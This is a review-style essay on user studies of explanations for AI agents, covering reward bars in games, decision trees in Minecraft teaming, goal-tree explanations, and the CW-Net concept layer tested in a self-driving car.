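Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people with no training in AI. They built a strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four objects at each turn. The agent gains points for damage to enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies. It learned a separate value for each of six types of reward. All four groups of participants saw the game. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the six values, one saw both, and one saw neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent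 made its decisions.

The researchers marked the descriptions against four basic concepts. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012) and the maps a weaker one (p = 0.086). The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which expected large penalties for hitting its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its values while making some moves at random, some of which hit allies. Eight people noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

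Part of the bars' advantage may come from the tutorial, which introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score. People who saw the bars were more likely to write that the agent maximises its score and looks ahead. The eight people who found the flaw are better evidence, since they could not have learned the answer from the tutorial.

The explanations did not reliably help with prediction. In four of the 14 situations, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right, so explanations could add little. In three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One person with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group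 did worse than guessing. No group showed signs of improving over the session.

Having both explanations also slowed people down by more than the sum of the slowdowns from the maps alone and the bars alone. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

This gap between describing and predicting resembles the one between plans and actions. A person can learn that the agent weighs enemy damage against its own losses and still be unable to work out which will matter more on a particular map without the numbers for that map. Here, participants received those numbers only after making their predictions.

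### Identifying an agent's priorities

Reward bars did better in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in which Septon and colleagues asked people what different agents preferred. The first study had 127 participants after screening and used four agents that drove on a simulated highway. One of these agents earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. The second study had 159 participants after screening and used three Pacman agents. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them.

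The researchers varied whether participants saw reward bars for individual decisions or short videos without bars. They also varied whether the states shown were randomly chosen or decisive, meaning that the agent's choice made a big difference to its expected reward. The bars explain single decisions, while a set of decisive states summarises the agent's general behaviour.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. The decisive states helped only in Pacman, and adding them to the bars made no significant difference overall. They may have helped with close calls. On the highway agent that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for lane changes, these were the success rates:

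| | Decisive states | Random states |
|---|---|---|
| With reward bars | 55% | 44% |
| Without reward bars | 26% | 18% |

The uncertainty ranges around 55% and 44% overlap widely. Without the bars, people got less than a third of the answers right, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random.

The task favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. They asked participants about the agents' priorities among types of reward, and the bars display a value for each type. For Pacman, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars display. The agents used HRA, the older method whose itemised values can be badly wrong about the agent's future. The researchers checked that HRA did not harm driving performance, but this is little evidence that the values were accurate. The experiment is good evidence that people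 can read the bars, but weaker evidence that the bars describe the agent accurately.

The ratings barely reflected the improvement. On the highway, people were equally confident and satisfied with and without the bars. In Pacman, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 for the three groups shown bars, decisive states or both, although the two groups with bars gave significantly more correct answers than the group with only decisive states.

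### Working alongside an agent

An explanation also takes time to read, which matters if the reader has a job to do. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured this effect in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building. A person builds a house from 89 objects while a computer-controlled helper collects materials and makes some of the parts. Two hand-written decision trees, each with four leaves, control the helper. One infers what the person is doing, and the other uses that to choose the helper's next job. Displaying the trees gives a faithful explanation because they are what controls the helper.

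In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play each with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the trees' current output, and with the trees themselves. The game stopped every two minutes for questions. The phrase and the trees both helped people understand how the helper made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do. This is a better result for prediction than Anderson and colleagues found, probably because a person can learn a four-leaf tree in full and there is no network behind it.

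In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the helper as fast as they could. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed 17 as experts and 13 as novices. Novices finished faster with the phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. The researchers suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative helper, so reading about it only distracted them.

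Experts were also faster when they saw only the tree that chooses the helper's jobs than when they saw both trees. Paleja and colleagues call the job-choosing tree the low-level policy and the other tree the high-level policy, but the result doesn't compare action-level with plan-level explanations. The low-level tree chooses jobs that take many movements, so its choices correspond to subtasks, and programmed routines produce the movements without any explanation. The high-level tree contains a guess about the human and no plan. The comparison also rests on only 17 experts split between two groups.

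Participants rated the helper with trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the helper with no explanation, although all three helpers ran the same program. The experts who gave these ratings had worked more slowly with explanations.

### Goal or belief?

Researchers who build virtual characters for training simulations had already asked which part of a plan best explains an action. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues represent a character's behaviour as a *goal tree*. The main goal is at the top and divides into successively smaller goals, with actions at the bottom. Beliefs attached to each branch determine when it applies.

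Suppose a cook cycles to the shop. The immediate goal is to get to the shop, the higher goal is to buy ingredients, and the cook might believe that the car has broken down. All three come from the plan, but the goals explain what the action is for, while the belief explains why the cook cycled instead of driving, which is the kind of question an action-level explanation has to answer.

In one experiment, eight navy instructors picked the most useful explanation for each of 12 actions in a shipboard fire drill. In another, 20 people with no firefighting experience did the same for 16 actions of a lead firefighter. The table gives the percentage of answers for each explanation, grouped by how the action fits into the plan.

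| Participants | Role of the action in the plan | Immediate goal | Higher goal | Belief | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | One of several steps, all needed | 33 | 50 | 13 | not offered |
| Instructors | A step in a fixed sequence | 51 | 21 | 28 | not offered |
| Lay people | One of several steps, all needed | 25 | 16 | 50 | 9 |
| Lay people | A step in a fixed sequence | 43 | 14 | 34 | 10 |
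| Lay people | One of several alternatives | 8 | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| Lay people | Done only under some condition | 2 | 2 | 97 | 0 |

When the firefighter could have done something else, lay people overwhelmingly preferred explanations that gave the firefighter's belief. This makes sense because the goal would have been the same whichever action the firefighter chose. When every step was necessary, lay people were divided.

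Harbers and colleagues suggest that people who know a task prefer explanations that give goals, while newcomers prefer ones that give beliefs, because beliefs are harder to infer. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Lay people most wanted beliefs for two kinds of action, and the instructors were shown neither kind. For steps in a fixed sequence, the two groups chose beliefs at similar rates, 28% and 34%. Most of the remaining difference comes from three actions judged by eight instructors.

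*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, describes a third experiment, on making pancakes, which all 30 participants knew how to do. Explaining an action by its immediate goal worked slightly better on average, but the best explanation depended on the action. Even the highest average rating for any group of actions was only 3.4 out of 5. When participants built their own explanations from the tree, they used an average of 1.7 goals or beliefs, so one was often not enough.

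Harbers and colleagues therefore recommend giving both the immediate goal and the belief. They make an exception for actions with alternatives, where the immediate goal can be uninformative. For example, when the cook cycles to the shop, the immediate goal is to get there, which would be the same if the cook drove, so the explanation should use the higher goal of buying ingredients.

Kopecka and colleagues later tested the combination on a larger scale. Each participant rated explanations of 28 actions from 1 to 7, with seven explanations of each of four kinds. The median totals were 42 out of 49 for a goal and a belief together, 38 for a belief, 36 for a goal and 20 for restating the action. Participants clearly preferred the combination, but they only read about the robot and did not have to predict anything.

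Age may affect the preference too. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes an experiment at a camp for children with diabetes, in which 19 children and 19 parents chose either a goal or a belief as the explanation for each of nine robot actions. For example, a robot that told a boy to take dextrose could give its belief that he did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, or its goal of teaching him how to cope. The median child chose the goal for six actions and the median parent for seven. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it is only one action in nine.

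In all these goal-tree studies, people chose or rated explanations, but nobody tested whether the explanations improved their understanding. The explanations people prefer also need not be faithful. Harbers and colleagues point out that two trees with different structures can produce the same behaviour but different explanations. They suggest adding background beliefs that the character always holds, which make its explanations more informative. This may help with teaching, but these beliefs never affect which action the character chooses.

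A longer study measured what people did after hearing explanations. For two and a half to three months, children aged 6 to 14 with diabetes used a robot and its on-screen version, which at different times gave explanations based on reasons, explanations based on emotions, or no explanations. The children followed its task suggestions more often when it gave no explanation, and Kaptein found no other effects. It is unclear why. Explanations might bore children or help them see that a suggestion is not worth following.

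### Steps and forces

One experiment, *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019), came close to comparing plan-level and action-level explanations. It used a robot that opens medicine bottles. The robot is not a reinforcement learning agent, because it learned from a person wearing gloves that recorded movement and pressure. A symbolic explanation showed the steps the robot was taking, and a haptic explanation showed the forces in its grip. According to Inverse, 150 students took part. Some saw one kind of explanation, some saw both, some saw a text summary, and some saw no explanation.

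UCLA's *In Robots We Trust?* reports that trust was highest among people who saw the robot's steps and forces together and lowest among those who saw no explanation. In a follow-up, participants predicted the robot's next actions on a similar bottle, and those who predicted best also trusted it most. However, these people may have trusted the robot because they saw it succeed, and also happened to be good at following what it did.

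None of these experiments makes the same comparison for a reinforcement learning agent with a readable plan above a neural network. Rietz and colleagues did not test their two-level explanations on people, and a language model made the predictions in Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment. Saulières's survey covers papers only up to 2024, so a later test may exist.

The existing results may not carry over to such an agent. Participants mostly judged choices that already have names, such as attacking a fort or collecting materials, and seldom had to make sense of the movement of a robot's joints. Most spent no more than a few hours with an agent in a small game or a scripted scenario. They were mainly students, online volunteers and families. An engineer repairing a robot arm may need details that would distract a visitor.

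A direct test would show people the same trained agent with the plan, an explanation of individual actions, both or neither, and ask them at each point to predict the next subtask and the next movement. Judging by the 70 routes across the small grid, the plan should help people predict the subtask but do little to help them predict the movement. It is less certain whether an action-level explanation would help with the movement, since Anderson and colleagues' participants sometimes predicted worse when they had more to read.

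## A road test: explaining the choices of a self-driving car

Misunderstanding an agent in a small game does little harm, but a driver who supervises a self-driving car needs to know when the car is about to make a mistake. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) describes tests in which a safety driver could read the reasons for a real car's choices while it drove itself. The researchers, from MIT and the driverless car company Motional, call their method the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. They posted a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

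### How the car chooses a path

A perception module turns the car's sensor readings into a symbolic description of the scene, including the other road users, the map and the route. The planner, a neural network, takes this description as input and chooses a *trajectory*, the path the car should follow next. A controller then makes the car follow it. SDRL also gave its planner symbols, but a person could read that planner, whereas this one is a neural network.

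The planner works in four steps:

1. One part of the network proposes a set of candidate trajectories, and another compresses the scene into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder combines the scene with each candidate i to give a new list of numbers, zᵢ.
3. The final layer, R, turns each list into a score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ).
4. The car follows the candidate with the highest score, and the process starts again.

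The score estimates how closely a trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. The planner learned it from 80 hours of expert driving through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Reward decomposition needs a designer who can list the parts of the reward, but this planner's reward is a single learned number.

A trajectory covers many steering commands, so it is longer than a primitive action, but it is much shorter than a subtask such as "drive to the drop-off zone". An explanation of why the car chose one trajectory over another therefore falls between the plan level and the action level.

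### A layer of named concepts

Kenny and colleagues removed the final layer and put two new ones in its place. The first, C, turns zᵢ into probabilities for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, R′, computes a new score from those probabilities and nothing else:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

They trained the two layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The concepts had to match labels for the type of scenario, and the new scores had to favour the trajectory the original planner would have picked.

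In this design, information that the earlier layers extract from the scene can affect the score only through the concept probabilities, so the concepts are causes of the choice. Two candidates with identical probabilities get identical scores, even if they differ in other ways, and changing a probability by hand changes the input to the score. The display is therefore unlike the panel that shows "go to the key" when the network does not use it.

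The driver's dashboard displayed the probabilities for the chosen trajectory as percentages, but the choice depends on how the candidates compare. For an invented example, suppose a trajectory's score is twice the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" minus the probability of "close to another vehicle" (the real layer may be more complicated).

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
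|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 20% | 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Keep going | 40% | 30% | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

Braking scores 0.7 higher than "keep going", and the stopped vehicle accounts for 0.6 of that. If "keep going" also had 70% for the stopped vehicle, its score would be 1.1, and braking would still win, but only because of the other concept. The dashboard would show 70% and 20% in both cases. A high percentage on the display therefore contributes to the trajectory's score but may not be the reason it beat the alternatives. A list of differences like the one in reward decomposition would show whether it was.

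### The same driving from weak concepts

Kenny and colleagues first tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities. In these simulations the car moves as the planner directs, so its mistakes affect the rest of the drive. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries to the nuPlan challenge, although it was slightly weak at starting from a stop. With the concept layer added, every measure stayed within 1% of the original. Tomov (2026) gives the same 1% limit in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the *Nature* version.

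Many of these tests, however, simulate traffic with rule-based cars that follow the vehicle ahead and cannot react to cars in adjacent lanes. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Planners Meet Reality* that such passive traffic can hide a planner's deficiencies.

The concept layer was much worse at naming situations than at driving. In the preprint, only 23% of the concepts it reported were correct (its precision), though it found 77% of the real cases (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.31. For the *Nature* version, the researchers used 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Classification errors remained, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which cites the supplementary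 results.

Oddly, a planner can drive almost as well as before using concepts it often gets wrong. I suspect the probabilities carry information not covered by their names. For instance, a probability of 12% instead of 9% for "close to cyclist" might partly reflect how sharply a path bends. The number would still be a true cause of the choice, but its label would describe that cause incompletely. The neurons labelled "slow" in a robot arm had a similar problem.

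### Parked cars and a traffic cone

The researchers then put CW-Net in a real car. A safety driver engaged self-driving at the start of each test and took over if the car drove unsafely, while an engineer and a researcher rode along. All the tests in the preprint took place on a closed course or private lot. Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas, but The Rundown reports that a person was driving during those recordings.

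In the first incident, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display pointed to "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car away from them and turned self-driving back on. The probability of the concept fell, and the car drove on.

This is the weakest of the three cases. The researchers used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts run in parallel with the scoring and do not determine it, so the design did not guarantee a faithful explanation. The evidence for the explanation is that the concept rose and fell as the car stopped and started, and that the car moved after the driver repositioned it. But repositioning the car changed more than its distance from the parked cars. Towing the parked cars away and leaving the test car where it was would have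 been a cleaner experiment.

The second incident allowed a cleaner check. The car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. They aligned the curves of speed and concept probability over time and measured the distances between the runs, which were 1.12 and 1.6, against an average of more than 200 for random events. Across their tests, the car also tended to slow down when the probability of this concept rose above 50%.

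Removing the cone refuted the driver's explanation but did not by itself confirm the other one. The encoder takes the candidate trajectory as input along with the scene, so it might assign a braking path a high probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" partly because the path brakes. Comparing that probability with the one for a path that keeps going would help separate the effect of the scene from the effect of the braking. A better test would be to lower the concept's probability by hand and check whether the planner still chose to stop.

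Even if the concept was the cause, something at that spot must have triggered it. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to a resemblance between the current scene and training scenes with stopped vehicles, but cannot explain why the network detected the resemblance. The attribution would still help an engineer a lot, because she would stop moving cones and start examining the training scenes.

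### The cyclist

In the third set of tests, the driver engaged self-driving while approaching a cyclist. The driver was told to do so at a speed that felt safe, because that speed determined how fast the car went afterwards. The car stopped every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. Over repeated runs, the driver noticed the low reading and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds.

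A later analysis found that the caution was justified. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The car's built-in rule-based systems overrode the planner and forced the stop. MIT News describes these systems as an emergency braking procedure that started when the car got too close.

So the planner's choice of trajectory and the car's stop had different explanations. CW-Net could explain only the planner's choice, and the car never completed that trajectory. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. This is true of the planner's choices but not always of the car's actions, as the cyclist incident in the same article shows.

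MIT News credits the explanations with showing that the planner had chosen a collision course, but the dashboard showed only a low percentage. That figure had at least two possible explanations. The planner may have been ignoring the cyclist, or it may have been taking the cyclist into account while the concept layer failed to name it. The F1 score of 0.31 made the second explanation quite plausible. The researchers suggested in the preprint's conclusion that the planner might need more training scenes with cyclists or a different training method for rare concepts. Neither change would help if the planner receives no information about cyclists.

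The low reading was still useful because it showed a mismatch between the car's behaviour and the planner's stated reasons, which was worth investigating. Watching the car would never have prompted an investigation, because the car did the right thing every time. The nuPlan scores had not prompted one either, even though the planner could not take cyclists into account.

The same problem can arise in any layered system where one component can override another. If a robot arm reaches for a cup and a collision guard halts it, a faithful account of the policy would explain the reach but not the halt. An explanation of the arm's behaviour has to start by identifying the component that determined the movement. In the car, engineers could do this by recording the planner's chosen trajectory alongside the one the car followed. If the two match, the planner's concepts are relevant; otherwise, the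 explanation has to come from whatever overruled the planner. This should be easy for a rule-based backup because the rule that fired is readable, as with the trees that explain a safety shield.

Without such a record, a more interpretable planner could even mislead the driver. If "close to cyclist" had read 90% while the planner still chose a bad trajectory, the driver would have had good reason to believe that the planner was stopping for the cyclist.

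### What the online studies measured

The preprint includes an online study with 120 people that recreated the three incidents. One group saw CW-Net's concept-based explanation and the other saw a generic explanation of similar length. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 in the first group and 5.46 in the second, a large and statistically significant difference.

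The study shows that people accept the explanation and revise a wrong belief because of it, but not that they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The researchers used three incidents in which the display had been helpful, and the control group received no evidence against the driver's belief. A confident but mistaken concept might have changed people's beliefs just as much, and the concept layer makes many mistakes.

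The *Nature* version adds tests of prediction, the most demanding measure of understanding. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. This comparison is much fairer than one with a generic text, because an attentive passenger would go by speed and steering. The concepts improved people's predictions, including predictions of surprising events. According to a Czech news report, Volný's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, the gains were largest where the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition.

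### What the test adds

Testing the method on the road mattered because the most informative incident, in which the car stopped safely for the wrong reason, depended on a backup brake. A test of the planner alone would not have included that brake. The road tests also recorded a change in the driver's behavior, as the driver engaged self-driving from lower speeds. Few of the other studies of explanations recorded a change in what people did.

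However, the researchers picked out these three incidents as notable, and all three involved the same experimental planner. The incidents show that a concept display can correct a driver's mistaken belief in a real car, but not how often it would do so, how often it would create a mistaken belief instead, or whether it would prevent any crashes.

The explanation does not extend below the level of the trajectory. "Approaching stopped vehicle, 70%" may explain why the car brakes, but not each adjustment the controller makes to the brake or steering wheel. It also helps little when two trajectories score almost the same. If one path gives a parked van 20 centimetres more room than another, their scores will differ because of small differences in the percentages, and "71% instead of 70%" is not a reason that a driver can use.

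Time is the other constraint. The Rundown reports, citing the project's own page, that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them. The safety driver noticed the missing cyclist concept only after several runs at the same cyclist, on a closed course with two colleagues in the car. A driver who meets a cyclist once, in traffic, has to notice that a number is too low, work out what that implies and brake before the car gets too close.
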